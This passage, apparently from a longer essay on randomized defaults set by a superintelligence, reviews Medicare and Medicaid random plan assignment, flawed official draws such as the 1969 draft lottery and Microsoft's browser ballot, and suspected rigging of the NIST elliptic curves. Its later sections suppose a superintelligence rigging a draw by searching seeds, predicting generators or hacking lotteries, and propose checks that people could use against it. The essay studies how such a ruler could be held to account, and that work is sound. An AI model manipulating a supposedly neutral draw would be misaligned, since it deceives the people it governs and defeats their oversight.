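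People who disapprove of a lottery also won't necessarily resent losing one more than losing in some other way. Thomas and colleagues cite a study of people whom a vaccination scheme had at first passed over. These people were more likely to refuse the vaccine later if the scheme had used a lottery than if they hadn't been told how it worked, but even more likely to refuse if it had put certain high-risk groups first.

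Lotteries for burdens meet similar resistance. Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey (1997), in *Fairness and Competence in Democratic Decisions*, asked a large representative sample of Swiss people how the country should choose sites for nuclear waste. Only 26 percent found a lottery acceptable, according to Keren and Teigen. Respondents preferred negotiations, the existing procedure (which required parliament's approval), and even leaving the decision to foreign experts.

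But the Swiss researchers also concluded that people accept a lottery if it is limited to efficient options. A draw among sites that geologists have already found safe is different from a draw that might put the waste under a city. The same condition would suit a randomized default, and if a bad option won, people would have good reason to blame whoever left it on the list.

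## Random assignment in public health insurance

Since 2006, the US government has randomly assigned drug insurance plans to millions of people on low incomes who don't choose one themselves. Unlike the experiments on advance directives, which only measured people who returned a form, this assignment also covers people who never open the letter about it, and researchers can follow them for years in Medicare's records.

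Medicare is the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and for some younger disabled people. Private insurers run its drug benefit, Part D, and compete for members. Part D had 55.8 million members in 2025, according to *The Medicare prescription drug program (Part D)* (2026), a yearly report by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. About 24 percent of members received a subsidy that pays most or all of their premiums and charges.

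Brot-Goldberg, Layton and colleagues (2023), in *The Behavioral Foundations of Default Effects*, studied the poorest of these people, who also qualify for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. They pay practically the same to use any of the free plans. In 2020 they paid $1.30 for a generic drug and $3.90 for a branded one, as long as their plan covered it. The plans differ mainly in which drugs they cover. In New York in 2009, six of the nine free plans covered the cholesterol drug Lipitor and three did not. Someone in one of those three had to pay the full price, take a different drug or change plans.

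### How the draw works

Each year, insurers submit their premiums for the next year. Medicare then sets the subsidy in each region at the average premium there, and plans priced at or below the subsidy are free to people who receive it in full. When someone on Medicaid is about to turn 65, Medicare picks one of these free plans for her at random and writes to tell her which one. During the study period, 2007 to 2015, she could choose a different plan before her cover started or switch at the start of any later month.

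CMS's *Auto-enrollment Process* (2005) is an explanation of the draw by the agency that runs Medicare. The law required a "random basis", and CMS chose a draw in two steps. It first divides people equally among the insurers with at least one free plan, then divides each insurer's share equally among its free plans. In its example, a region has four insurers:

| Insurer | Free plans | Share of people, two-step draw | Share of people, one draw among all plans |
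|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 25% | 14% |
| B | 1 | 25% | 14% |
| C | 2 | 25% | 29% |
| D | 3 | 25% | 43% |

If Medicare drew once among all seven plans, insurer D could raise its share further by entering more copies of a plan. Because Medicare instead draws an insurer first and then one of that insurer's plans, a copy only takes members from D's other plans. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues say the design is meant to prevent this kind of copying, the same weakness of simple lotteries that came up in the discussion of quantilizers. The design works only if Medicare knows which plans belong to the same insurer. A superintelligence drawing among ways of life or school curricula would find it harder to tell which options were copies.

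*The Role of Beneficiary-Centered Assignment for Medicare Part D* (Hoadley, Summer and colleagues, 2007) gives two reasons why CMS wanted to assign members to plans at random. CMS did not want to steer anyone towards a particular plan, and it wanted to attract insurers to a new market by guaranteeing each an equal share of members. Insurers told their investors how many of these members they expected to get. Random assignment was therefore fair to the insurers, who were competing for a limited number of members, but the members were the ones who suffered from a poor match.

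Medicare may also have to reassign people it has already placed. If a plan's premium rises above the subsidy, the plan is no longer free. Medicare then writes in October to the members it placed there and, unless they object, moves them on 1 January to another free plan. They go to a plan from the same insurer if it has another free one in the region, and otherwise to one drawn at random. Medicare does not move people who chose the plan themselves unless the plan is closing. This respects their choice, but *To Switch or Be Switched*, an analysis by the health policy research organization KFF, found that people who stayed in plans that were no longer free faced increasingly high premiums.

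### What happened to people who did nothing

Medicare records which plan it randomly assigned to each person, even if the person turned it down. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues used these records to find that 84 percent of new members started in their assigned plan and 16 percent chose another. After five years, only 45 percent had ever made an active choice, and even among the sickest people, no more than half had.

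Some of those who kept their plan may have been assigned their favourite by chance. If there are five free plans and each person has one favourite, an even draw gives 20 percent of people their favourite. At least 64 percent (84 minus 20) would then have started in a plan that was not their favourite and kept it, and at least 35 percent would still never have chosen after five years.

People might also keep a plan because they dislike switching. To test this, Brot-Goldberg and colleagues looked at plans whose new premium was within a few dollars of the subsidy. Insurers set their premiums before they knew the subsidy, so it was largely luck whether a plan landed just above or just below it, and the members on either side were similar. Fewer than 1 percent of members changed plans when theirs stayed free, compared with 97 percent when it didn't, nearly all because Medicare moved them. Anyone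 who hated switching would have paid the few dollars a month to keep their old plan. Only 0.5 percent of those who were moved went back during the following year.

Dislike of the new charge explains at most a quarter of the effect. Medicare did not move members of the same plans who had originally chosen them, and the share of these members who switched rose by only about 20 percentage points when the plans began to charge.

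Brot-Goldberg and colleagues then compared the change in the two groups' drug spending from the two years before the new premiums to the year after. Among people whose default had become a random new plan, spending fell by 6.4 percent relative to the others, or about $213 from a base of $3,329. The fall was as large for drugs that treat conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure, and it lasted at least two years. Some people probably switched to cheaper drugs that worked as well. If all drugs of the same type were interchangeable, which is an extreme assumption, the fall would be 2.1 percent.

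The random draw let the researchers measure how much a poor match matters. For each person, they calculated what share of her earlier prescriptions each free plan would cover, and sorted the plans into fifths from worst to best. Everyone had the same chance of being assigned to each fifth, whatever her illnesses. People assigned to the worst fifth cut their drug spending by 12.6 percent, and everyone else cut theirs by 4.3 percent. Among the tenth of people whose free plans differed most, those assigned to the worst fifth cut their spending by nearly 30 percent, while those assigned to the best fifth made no detectable cut. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from poorly matched plans, and little from the move itself.

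Yet people in the worst-fitting plans were only 2.3 percentage points more likely to choose for themselves than people in the best-fitting ones. Those in the worst-fitting plans found out at the pharmacy that something was wrong, without having to study any documents.

### Why a bad draw did not make people choose

Economists often attribute the stickiness of defaults to the effort of choosing. On this view, a person chooses when the gain outweighs the effort, so her loss from a bad default can never exceed the effort of leaving it, and the worse the default is, the more people leave. Some economists have argued that under certain conditions the best default is a terrible one, because it makes everybody choose. A random default would have part of this advantage, since the people it served worst would be the first to leave.

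The Medicare figures are hard to fit to this view. In the group whose plans differed most, people in the worst-fitting plans gave up about $1,112 worth of drugs. They could have returned to their old plan for at most $72 a year, but 92.4 percent made no choice. If they valued the drugs at their price, each of them must have been willing to lose at least $1,040 to avoid the effort of choosing. Another 3.4 percent chose even when their plan fitted well, so they must have found choosing almost effortless. Only 4.2 percent fall in between. Brot-Goldberg and colleagues find such a split implausible, especially as going back to the old plan required no search.

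The researchers also studied 32,852 people whose plans closed. Medicare randomly assigned a new plan to those who did not choose one. If choosing always took each person the same effort, nearly everyone should choose either both times or neither time, but 26.5 percent chose only once. Among people who had chosen the closing plan themselves, only about a quarter chose again. The researchers estimate that a third of the variation in people's attention comes from lasting differences between them and two-thirds from temporary circumstances.

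They conclude that people mostly choose when something happens to draw their attention, and that how much they stand to lose hardly matters. Many may also not know that they can switch, or that plans cover different drugs. If so, nothing limits the harm a bad default can do, and the planner should make the default as good as possible for the people who will keep it. This weakens the hope that a randomized default would correct itself as people who were assigned bad plans found out what they wanted and left.

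### Matching people to plans

The main alternative to random assignment is to give each person a default plan that covers the drugs she already takes. The University of Chicago's *Should Medicare enrollees be ‘nudged’?*, a summary of the study, describes Maine as the only state that does this for subsidized Medicare members.

Hoadley and colleagues report that Maine began by comparing three months of each person's prescriptions with the drugs that ten plans covered. Medicare's random assignment had put one in four people in a plan that covered less than 60 percent of their drugs. The state moved everyone whose plan covered less than 85 percent to another plan, and sent them a letter with a number to call if they objected. It also wrote to people whose plans were adequate but not the best, and offered to help them switch.

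CMS did not let every state go this far. New Jersey wanted to match its Medicaid members in the same way but did not get permission. Nevada ran a smaller programme that helped older people pay for drugs. It planned to start its members in one of the plans that covered most of the 100 drugs they used most, then look for a better plan for each person. CMS refused, saying this was not "random". It apparently considered even excluding the plans that covered the fewest common drugs too much like steering.

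People rarely accepted help that they had to ask for. Connecticut sent 65,000 people vouchers for a pharmacist's advice on their plan, and most did not use them. In Nevada, about 10 percent of members returned a form asking for help. When New York told certain members which plan suited them best and enrolled them unless they objected, fewer than 2 percent objected. People keep their assigned plan whether it was matched to them or chosen at random, so a low number of objections is little evidence of whether they are well served.

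Matching could also save money. The government pays the difference between what a plan charges for a drug and the few dollars a subsidized member pays. In 2007, a member taking Abilify, a drug for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, could cost the government up to $242 a month more in one free plan than in another. According to Pitt Public Health's *Simple Change to Medicare Part D Would Yield $5 Billion in Savings*, Yuting Zhang and colleagues simulated matching with records from 2008 and 2009. Fierce Healthcare's *Changing Medicare Part D could save $5B* reports that matching would have saved $5 billion in 2009 and cut the share of prescriptions needing a special review from 29 to 20 percent.

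Hoadley and colleagues point out that it is easy to design a system that matches people to the plan that covers most of their drugs, or one that matches them to the plan that costs the government least, but that the two would send some people to different plans. Somebody has to decide which aim comes first, and a random draw avoids that decision. Past prescriptions are also an imperfect guide to which plan is best, because a plan may leave out a drug when a cheaper one works as well, and a patient might be better off switching.

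Matching also affects insurers. Pennsylvania, which also matched people, sent about 70 percent of them to three plans. If CMS had matched people everywhere from the start, fewer insurers might have joined, and those that did would have had less reason to keep premiums low. Pink Sheet's *Intelligent Assignment Of Part D LIS-Eligibles Could Raise New Challenges* reports that some members of MedPAC also expected new problems. But state officials told Hoadley and colleagues that matching had not disrupted their markets or cost much.

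The evidence that matching helps is less direct than the evidence that random plans hurt. The state officials believed that matching made it easier for members to get their drugs, but no state had measured the savings systematically, and Brot-Goldberg and colleagues had to leave Maine out because their data did not record its matched plans. Their best argument for matching is that people who were randomly assigned a good plan kept taking their medicines.

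### Random assignment in Medicaid

Thirty-eight state Medicaid programmes use a similar default, according to the University of Chicago. In New York City, people who did not choose a private plan in time were assigned one at random. *What Difference Does a Health Plan Make?* (Geruso, Layton and Wallace, 2020) followed nearly 70,000 of these people across ten plans between 2008 and 2012. All the plans charged their members the same, so differences in members' care came from how the plans managed it.

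People in the lowest-spending plan received about 30 percent less care, measured by cost, than they would have in the highest-spending one. In the version published in 2023, Geruso and colleagues put the gap at 25 percent or more. The cheaper plans spent less because they provided less of everything, including inexpensive and valuable care such as cholesterol drugs, not because they paid doctors less or kept people healthier. Their members went to hospital more often for avoidable reasons.

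Agafiev Macambira, Geruso and colleagues (2023), in *The Private Provision of Public Services*, studied nearly 100,000 Medicaid members who were randomly assigned to a public system or private plans. Costs were 10 percent lower in the private plans, mostly because members used fewer or cheaper drugs, and quality did not fall. The 6.4 percent drop in Medicare may therefore include some drugs that people did not need, although the drop for chronic conditions suggests that they did need others.

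The New Yorkers reacted more strongly to a bad assignment than the Medicare members did. Those randomly assigned to lower-spending plans were 71 percent more likely to leave than those assigned to higher-spending plans. A plan that spent 10 percent more on its randomly assigned members had a market share about 4 percentage points higher among people who chose for themselves. The state's published quality ratings, the only information it gave people about the plans at the time, did not predict their choices.

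So a state that used its own ratings to assign people to plans would have sent them to different plans from the ones they tended to choose. Geruso and colleagues calculate that spreading the people who chose their own plans evenly across the plans would have saved $559 million a year, about 4 percent of spending on these plans. A government can therefore have a financial reason to prefer random assignment to people's own choices, and calling the assignment neutral would hide that reason.

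### The rule in 2026

Medicare still runs the draw. CMS's *Reassignment* describes the same yearly procedure and lists the people CMS moved for January 2026. The wording of the regulation's provision for moving members appears unchanged between the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) and a copy that CustomsMobile checked in February 2026.

The list of plans in the draw has shrunk. Between 2007 and 2015, 92 percent of people had at least five free plans in their draw. According to KFF's *Medicare Part D in 2025*, there were fewer free plans in 2025 than in any year since the programme began, and MedPAC (2025) found that some regions had only one. Where only one plan is free, the draw has only one possible result, so insurers' pricing determines the assignment. The number of free plans was roughly stable in 2026, but MedPAC remained worried about some regions.

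Insurers also design the plans in the draw. According to MedPAC (2022), most large insurers offer up to three plans and aim one of them at subsidized members. The draw can stop CMS from favouring a plan, but it cannot make insurers offer good ones. It also reaches fewer people than it used to. KFF's *Medicare Part D Enrollment, Premiums, and Cost Sharing in 2026* reports that most subsidized members are now in combined medical and drug plans, which are not part of the draw.

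### An AI that could explain every plan

The people in the main study were poor and over 65, and many were ill, so defaults may be less sticky in a wider population. They also got letters, whereas an AI could tell someone that her new plan leaves out two of her five medicines, answer her questions and make the change if she said yes. Such a conversation should help if misunderstanding was part of the problem. Since attention comes and goes, an AI could also try again on another day, or speak up when a pharmacist refused a prescription.

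Pennsylvania's programme received almost 80,000 calls when it first matched about 150,000 people to plans, which is some sign that people want such conversations. But the callers mostly wanted to know what was happening, whether they were losing their cover and whether they had to do anything. Many might have told an AI to leave things as they were.

An AI that explains plans well would also influence which ones people choose, because it would decide whom to approach, when, and which plan to mention first. If people trusted it, most would probably take the plan it said covered their medicines, and the result would be nearly the same as with a matched default. Those who ignored it would keep a random plan it knew was wrong for them. In this case random assignment would protect nobody's freedom, because a matched default can be just as easy to refuse.

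CMS is already in a similar position, since Maine could match people to plans using three months of prescription records. It would be better to pick each person's plan at random from the free plans that cover everything she takes. The AI would have to decide that coverage was what mattered, but few members would disagree. The random choice would only be between plans that served her equally well, and insurers that covered more drugs would get more members.

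This solution depends on a shared standard that anyone can check against a list, and no such list exists for a default on religious teaching in schools. The AI could explain the options to every parent, but it would have nothing like prescriptions to show what suited the parents who never replied. If those parents behaved like Medicare's members, most would still have their randomly assigned default five years later.

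## Draws that failed, and how a draw can be checked

A Medicare member cannot tell from her letter whether CMS picked her plan at random. People who doubted other official draws have sometimes found out whether those draws were random by testing the results, running the code or working out what the officials had done.

### The draft lottery of December 1969

On 1 December 1969, the US Selective Service System, which ran the military draft, drew lots to decide the order in which it would call up men aged 19 to 26. Officials put each of the 366 possible birthdays in a capsule and drew the capsules from a bowl. The first date drawn was 14 September, so men born on that day were first in line. Men born late in the year soon appeared to have received more than their share of early places.

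Starr (1997), in *Nonrandom Risk*, shows several ways to test whether a draw was fair. In a fair draw, about half of the first 183 dates drawn should come from the first half of the year. In the 1970 draft lottery, the split between the first and second halves was 74 to 109, and a fair draw would be that uneven only about once in 4,000 times. Starr also measured the correlation between a date's place in the calendar and its place in the draw, which should be close to 0. It was −0.226, and fewer than one fair draw in 10,000 would give a figure that far from 0. The 1971 lottery used a better procedure, and its split was 94 to 88.

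Fienberg (1971), in *Randomization and Social Affairs*, traces the problem to the mixing. Officials put the January capsules in a box, added the February ones and pushed the two lots together with a piece of cardboard, then did the same with each later month. The January capsules were mixed 11 times this way and the December ones only once. An officer shook the box, carried it up and down three flights of stairs, and poured the capsules into a deep bowl. Nobody stirred them, and the people drawing mostly took capsules from the top.

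The Selective Service had made much the same mistake in 1940. Officials poured 9,000 numbered capsules into a bowl in lots of about 100, then stirred them with a paddle that witnesses thought was too small to reach deep enough. No number between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws, which is practically impossible by chance.

There is no sign that anyone rigged the 1969 draw. The captain in charge did not know which end of the box he had poured from, and if he had poured from the other end, men born early in the year might have gone first. For him, the result was as unpredictable as Stone's definition of a lottery requires. But somebody who had watched the capsules fall into the bowl and remembered where each one lay could have predicted part of the result, and a superintelligence with a camera in the room might have predicted most of it.

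Starr's tests work because the draw produced 366 results. A draw that sets one default for everybody produces only one, and no statistical test can show whether it was fair. Even a series of draws may prove little. Suppose a superintelligence tossed a coin for each of 20 common defaults, and the option people thought it favoured won 14 times. A fair coin would give that side 14 or more wins about 6 percent of the time.

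### Microsoft's browser ballot

In 2010, Microsoft began showing Windows users in Europe a screen on which they could choose a web browser. EU competition authorities had objected to the way it bundled its own browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows, and Microsoft agreed to list the leading browsers in random order. A Slovak website, DSL.sk, noticed that the order did not look random. The software architect Rob Weir (2010), in *Doing the Microsoft Shuffle*, copied the code and ran it 10,000 times in Internet Explorer and in Firefox, then ran a correct shuffle for comparison. The share of runs in which each browser came last was:

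| Browser in last place | Microsoft's code, run in Internet Explorer | Microsoft's code, run in Firefox | Correct shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer | 50.3% | 5.9% | 19.8% |
| Firefox | 12.5% | 6.2% | 19.8% |
| Opera | 25.4% | 12.0% | 20.9% |
| Chrome | 5.7% | 22.7% | 20.2% |
| Safari | 6.1% | 53.2% | 19.3% |

Microsoft's error was to use the standard sorting routine but make the answer to every comparison random. A sorting routine puts a list in order by comparing two items at a time. It saves time by assuming that the answers are consistent, so if A goes before B and B before C, A must go before C. Random answers break this assumption, and the result then depends on which comparisons the routine happens to make.

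A simple routine for ordering three items shows the bias. It starts with A, then tosses a coin to put B before or after A. A second toss decides whether C goes after both. If it doesn't, a third toss puts C in the middle or at the front. C therefore comes last in half of all runs, instead of a third, and lands in each of the other two positions in a quarter. Browsers use different sorting methods, which would explain why the same code favoured different browsers in Internet Explorer and Firefox.

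No routine of this kind can be exactly fair. If it makes at most m comparisons, each with even odds, the probability of any order is a whole number divided by 2 to the power m. Five browsers can appear in 120 orders, so a fair routine would give each order a probability of 1/120. But 120 is divisible by 3 and no power of 2 is, so no value of m can produce that probability.

The usual correct method is the Fisher–Yates shuffle, which dates from 1938. It picks one of the five browsers at random for the last place, then one of the remaining four for the place before it, and so on. Every order has the same probability, ⅕ × ¼ × ⅓ × ½ = 1/120. The method is easy to get slightly wrong. Two readers who commented on Weir's post suggested going through the list and swapping each item with one chosen at random from the whole list, including the places already dealt with. Five swaps with five options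 each give 3,125 equally likely sequences. Because 3,125 is not divisible by 120, the 120 orders cannot all be equally likely.

Weir thought the error was a beginner's mistake, not a plot. Microsoft changed the code within days, Kobie reported in *Microsoft tweaks browser ballot*. Outsiders could catch the mistake because the code ran on users' own computers, where anyone could read it and run it as often as they liked. They could not check a draw inside a superintelligence's own computers this way.

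A draw could also pass Weir's test and still be predictable. He points out that a central server could rotate the list by one place for each visitor. Each browser would then appear in each position exactly a fifth of the time, but whoever ran the server would know each visitor's list in advance.

### The suspected curves

The US elliptic-curve standards caused a different worry, because people suspected somebody of cheating. Many computers use elliptic curves to sign messages, so that the recipient knows who sent them. NIST, the US standards agency, published a set of curves in 2000. The main ones have the form

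y² = x³ − 3x + b,

where the arithmetic uses only remainders after division by a large prime number. Nearly every value of b seems to be safe, but someone who knew of a secret weakness might choose a b that had it. NIST's procedure therefore calculated b from a starting number, the seed, with a hash function. Such a function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows how to find an input that gives a chosen output.

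The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, supplied the seeds without explaining them. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, notes that cryptographers had reason to be suspicious, because the NSA put a backdoor into another standard, a random number generator.

Anyone could check that the hash of the seed gave the right b. But as the BADA55 Research Team, a group of cryptographers, explains, this checks a calculation and not the randomness of the seed. A designer who cannot work backwards from a weak curve to a seed can still try one seed after another until a weak curve turns up. If a fraction ε of all curves has the weakness, and the designer can try N of them, the chance of finding at least one is

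1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ,

according to *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016). With a weakness in one curve in a million, a designer who tries a million seeds has a 63 percent chance of success.

### Searching for an innocent-looking procedure

Some critics wanted the starting number to come from a constant such as π, because nobody could have chosen its digits. Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014), in *How to manipulate curve standards*, a parody of a manual for spies, showed that a designer could get round this too by choosing the procedure. They listed 17 constants, including π, e, √2 and cos(1). With reciprocals and different ways of cutting off the digits, these gave 73 starting numbers. They then allowed ten versions of a modern hash function, six lengths for the seed, and a few ways each of storing, counting and rounding, which nobody would find suspicious. Altogether there were

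73 × 10 × 6 × 2 × 5 × 2 × 2 × 8 = 1,401,600

procedures. They had no secret weakness to look for, so they searched for a harmless mark instead, the letters and digits BADA55 in one of the numbers that define the curve. This occurs in about one curve in 84,000. After a few hours on a cluster of computers, they had several procedures that produced it.

The BADA55 Research Team presented the best of these curves as if it were a serious proposal. It started from cos(1), which the team justified by saying that earlier designs had already used e, π and sin(1). A critic objected that cos(1) was an arbitrary choice and that π and e were much better known. The team then produced another curve with the same mark, starting from e.

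Publishing a procedure also does no good unless someone checks that it was followed. Brainpool, a German-led group, published curves in 2005 with the steps for deriving them from constants. The BADA55 Research Team found that those steps did not produce any of the standard Brainpool curves below 512 bits, and apparently nobody had tried to reproduce the curves before.

### Where the seeds came from

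Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) solved the puzzle with the company's AI model Claude, showing that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator. The best earlier account came from Jerry Solinas of the NSA, who remembered hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" but had forgotten the exact words. Valsorda (2026) describes the method in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* and reproduced it with his own program. The NSA started the generator with the current time in seconds, took 20 bytes at a time as a possible seed, and rejected those that gave an unsuitable curve. The seed for P-256, one of the curves, was the 1,842nd candidate the generator produced after starting at 01:52:34 GMT on 16 August 1997.

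Valsorda concludes that the NSA could not have rigged the curves, because it had too few seeds to search. Even if it could have started from any second in 1997 or 1998 and picked any of the first 16 suitable seeds after each start, it had only about a billion to choose from. An attack that the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described in 2017 would have needed about a trillion times as many. The estimate allows for 16 seeds per start because the NSA published only about half of the seeds that met all the known conditions, and nobody knows why it skipped the rest. For P-256, it passed over an earlier seed, the 876th.

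The same evidence would not clear a ruler that set defaults this way. A billion possibilities are too few to find an extremely rare kind of curve, but a default may have only ten options, so the ruler would need to try about ten starting times, on average, to get the option it wanted. If it searched a billion, it would have a 63 percent chance of finding one that gave the results it wanted in nine such draws at once. It could then start the generator at that second, and anyone who repeated the calculation would find nothing wrong.

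### Committing to the procedure in advance

A ruler cannot search for a procedure that gives the result it wants if it has to announce the procedure before anybody could know the result. Fienberg describes how US officials used a simple version of this in the 1917 draft lottery. Each man's registration card had a number, and the officials were going to draw from these numbers. People suspected that the officials would give favourable numbers to certain men after the draw, so the officials published the numbers on the cards several days before it.

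For a randomized default, a superintelligence would have to publish the list of options, the number assigned to each, the source of randomness and the exact time of the draw. It would also need a rule for technical failures. If it could blame a fault and repeat a coin toss once, its preferred option would win 75 percent of the time instead of 50. The skipped seeds show why outsiders should also see every discarded result.

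The announcement helps only if the superintelligence cannot work out the random number in advance. If the source is an ordinary generator that will start at noon on Friday, the superintelligence can run the same generator on Monday, see that it will give 7, and assign 7 to the option it wants. The NSA's generator would have allowed this, because anyone who knows the starting time can calculate everything that follows.

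### Numbers from many people

People could supply the random number themselves. Suppose there are three options, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and ten people each seal one of these numbers in an envelope. They open the envelopes together and add up the numbers, and the remainder after dividing by 3 decides the default. If the first nine numbers add up to 13, which leaves a remainder of 1, then a 0, 1 or 2 from Ann, the tenth person, gives a final remainder of 1, 2 or 0. As long as she picked each number with equal probability and nobody else knew her pick beforehand, every option has a one-in-three chance, even if the other nine were working for the superintelligence. This makes the method the best protection for a sceptic who can take part. Everyone else has to trust that at least one of the ten picked at random and kept the number secret.

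People who are far apart can use hashes instead of the envelopes. Each person appends a long random string to her number, publishes the hash of the result, and reveals the number and the string once everybody has published. Without the string, others could find her number early by hashing 0, 1 and 2 and seeing which hash matches hers.

When a draw combines numbers from several participants, the last person to reveal hers can work out the result before anyone else. If it is bad for her side, she can claim to have lost her number. If there are two options and a dropout triggers a new draw, this can raise her side's chance from 50 to 75 percent. One solution is for each participant to split her number into pieces and give them to the others, so that enough of them together can recover it. Another is to put the numbers in envelopes on a table in front of witnesses, so that nobody can claim to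 have lost one.

A superintelligence might guess a number that Ann makes up, so she should roll a die where it cannot see her. It might also break the hash function and read her number early. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affects systems in use, and neither algorithm is a hash function, but a system far more capable than Claude might find weaknesses in hash functions too. Sealing the number in a paper envelope avoids this risk because the envelope's security does not depend on mathematics.

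### Public beacons

A randomness beacon is a public service that publishes new random numbers at fixed times. NIST started one in 2013. A superintelligence could announce on Monday that it would use the number published at noon on Friday, and anyone could check the result afterwards. But people would have to trust whoever ran the beacon, and NIST also published the suspected curves.

Lotteries in several countries could serve as a beacon, since many people watch them and no single organization runs them all. Some cryptographers proposed using them to generate a new curve, the Million Dollar Curve. Bernstein (2016), in *Million Dollar Curve*, objected that people can control lotteries. An insider at the organization behind Hot Lotto, an American lottery, had secretly installed software on the computer that produced its random numbers, to win $14.3 million. According to Bernstein, investigators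 caught him only because Iowa required winners to give their names publicly.

Bernstein argued that an attacker would need to manipulate only the last lotteries to report, because the earlier results would already be known. The attacker could then search for a final result that led to a weak curve, and would have far more possibilities to try than a designer choosing among reasonable procedures. Bernstein had an interest in the matter because he had designed a rival curve, but his point about the last lotteries is sound. The problem would be worse with a superintelligence, which might be able to break into the computers of every lottery and beacon in the world. To control a draw among three default options, it would need to change only one number.

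### Whether a superintelligence can make a draw it cannot foresee

If a superintelligence has already announced which option heads stands for, predicting the coin in mid-air does not help it unless it can also touch the coin. It might be able to make such a prediction by measuring the throw precisely enough, since coins and dice follow the laws of mechanics. To control the result by prediction alone, though, it would have to foresee the throw at the time of the announcement, perhaps days earlier, which means foreseeing every movement of the person who throws.

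Radioactive decay offers stronger protection. According to standard quantum mechanics, nothing that anyone could measure beforehand determines when a particular atom will decay, so more computing power does not help. A superintelligence could count the decays in a small sample for one minute and pick option A if the count was even and B if it was odd. If it expects λ decays, the chance of an even count is

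½(1 + e^(−2λ)).

When a radioactive source produces an average of only ten decays per counting period, the probability that the count is even differs from one half by about one part in a billion. A superintelligence can therefore make a draw that it cannot foresee, provided that it actually uses the count.

Showing this to other people is harder, because the counter might display a number that the superintelligence had prepared. Physicists have a partial answer that uses two devices unable to communicate. In each round, a person gives each device a question, 0 or 1, and each device answers 0 or 1. The devices win if their answers differ when both questions are 1 and match in the other three cases.

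Devices that fix their answers in advance cannot win in all four cases. Call one device's answers a₀ and a₁, and the other's b₀ and b₁. To win the first three cases they need a₀ = b₀, a₀ = b₁ and a₁ = b₀, but then a₁ must equal b₁, and they lose the fourth. With questions chosen at random, they can win at most 75 percent of rounds on average. Devices that share a suitable quantum state can win about 85 percent. If two devices keep winning clearly more than 75 percent of rounds, at least some of their answers were not fixed in advance, even if the superintelligence built the devices.

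People can count the wins by hand, but two conditions are difficult to guarantee. The devices must be unable to signal each other during a round, and they must not have access to the questions in advance. People could choose the questions with dice. To rule out signals, they would have to search the equipment for hidden links designed by a superintelligence, or put the devices so far apart that light could not travel between them in time. They would then depend on clocks and cables that the superintelligence might also have built.

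If people cannot rule out that the superintelligence foresees the draw, they can follow Elster's suggestion and let it name the event while they decide which option goes with each result. They could roll dice to keep it from predicting those decisions, but then the dice alone would have been enough. Ten people with dice, envelopes and a room without cameras could run the whole draw. The superintelligence would still have written the list of options, and if it had included only options it liked equally, it would have no reason to rig the draw.

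## Is choosing to randomize a way of governing?

A ruler that sets a default by an honest draw, from a source it cannot predict, still chooses to hold the draw, even though it does not choose the winning option. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998), in *Second-Order Decisions*, list tossing a coin among the strategies people use to avoid making a decision, along with following a rule, taking small steps and asking someone else. They call the choice among these strategies a "meta-decision", which sensible people make by weighing the effort of thinking against the harm from mistakes. A coin toss takes almost no thought, so the main question is whether it causes too many mistakes or too much unfairness.

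They also describe random picking as a way of delegating to "fate", which takes away the sense of responsibility that a considered judgement might bring. A superintelligence has less excuse than most people for delegating this way, because thinking takes it little effort.

### The decisions that remain

Suppose a superintelligence has to set a default for medical records, which can be private, open to researchers or open to everyone. Sixty percent of people keep whatever default they get, and 10 percent of the others would choose to open their records to everyone. If the superintelligence draws separately for each person at equal odds, 24 percent of people end up with records open to everyone. Of these, 20 percent got that default and kept it, and 4 percent chose it. The result changes if the superintelligence makes any one of these decisions differently:

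| Decision | Alternative | Share with records open to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to draw | Make private records the default | 4% |
| Which options enter the draw | Leave out "open to everyone" | 4% |
| The odds | Give "open to everyone" one chance in ten | 10% |
| One draw or many | Draw once for everybody | 64% or 4% |
| How easily people can switch | Make it so hard that 90% keep the default | 31% |
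| How easily people can switch | Make it so easy that only 20% keep the default | 15% |

How often the superintelligence draws also matters. If it drew again every year for people who had never chosen, each would have a 98 percent chance of having open records at least once in ten years, and nobody can make a published record secret again. The superintelligence also decides which questions get a default at all, where the random numbers come from and when a draw has to be repeated.

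A superintelligence that sets the odds largely controls how many people end up with open records. By changing the odds alone, it could set the average share anywhere between 4 and 64 percent.

### Setting a procedure and choosing its result

This argument can prove too much. The framers of the US constitution created presidential elections, set a minimum age for candidates and gave small states extra weight. All of this affects who wins, but nobody says the framers chose the winner in 1960. Likewise, a referee who tosses a coin before a football match doesn't choose which team kicks off. Setting a procedure is different from choosing its result, and a superintelligence that holds an honest draw only sets the procedure.

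But the people who wrote the constitution were governing. The comparison therefore supports the claim that a superintelligence can avoid choosing what each person gets, but not the claim that the superintelligence has stopped governing.

The philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), explained how a procedure can make its own result fair. When people share a cake, we know beforehand that equal shares are fair, and we can get them by having the person who cuts the cake choose last. In a criminal trial, we also know the right result, which is to convict the defendant only if he is guilty, but no procedure always achieves it. Gambling has no such right result. If people bet freely at fair odds and nobody cheats, whatever they hold at the end is fair because fair bets led to it. Rawls called this pure procedural justice.

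A default chosen by lot can be fair in this way only if there is no better standard for judging it. That is plausible when two equal groups in a town want different days of rest, but not for drug insurance, because anyone can check whether a plan covers a patient's medicines. Rawls's gamblers also choose to play, with money that is rightfully theirs, whereas people who get a randomized default usually haven't agreed to a draw and didn't write the list of options. His argument therefore works best for questions without a better answer, when people have accepted both the list and the draw.

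### Losses that the ruler could prevent

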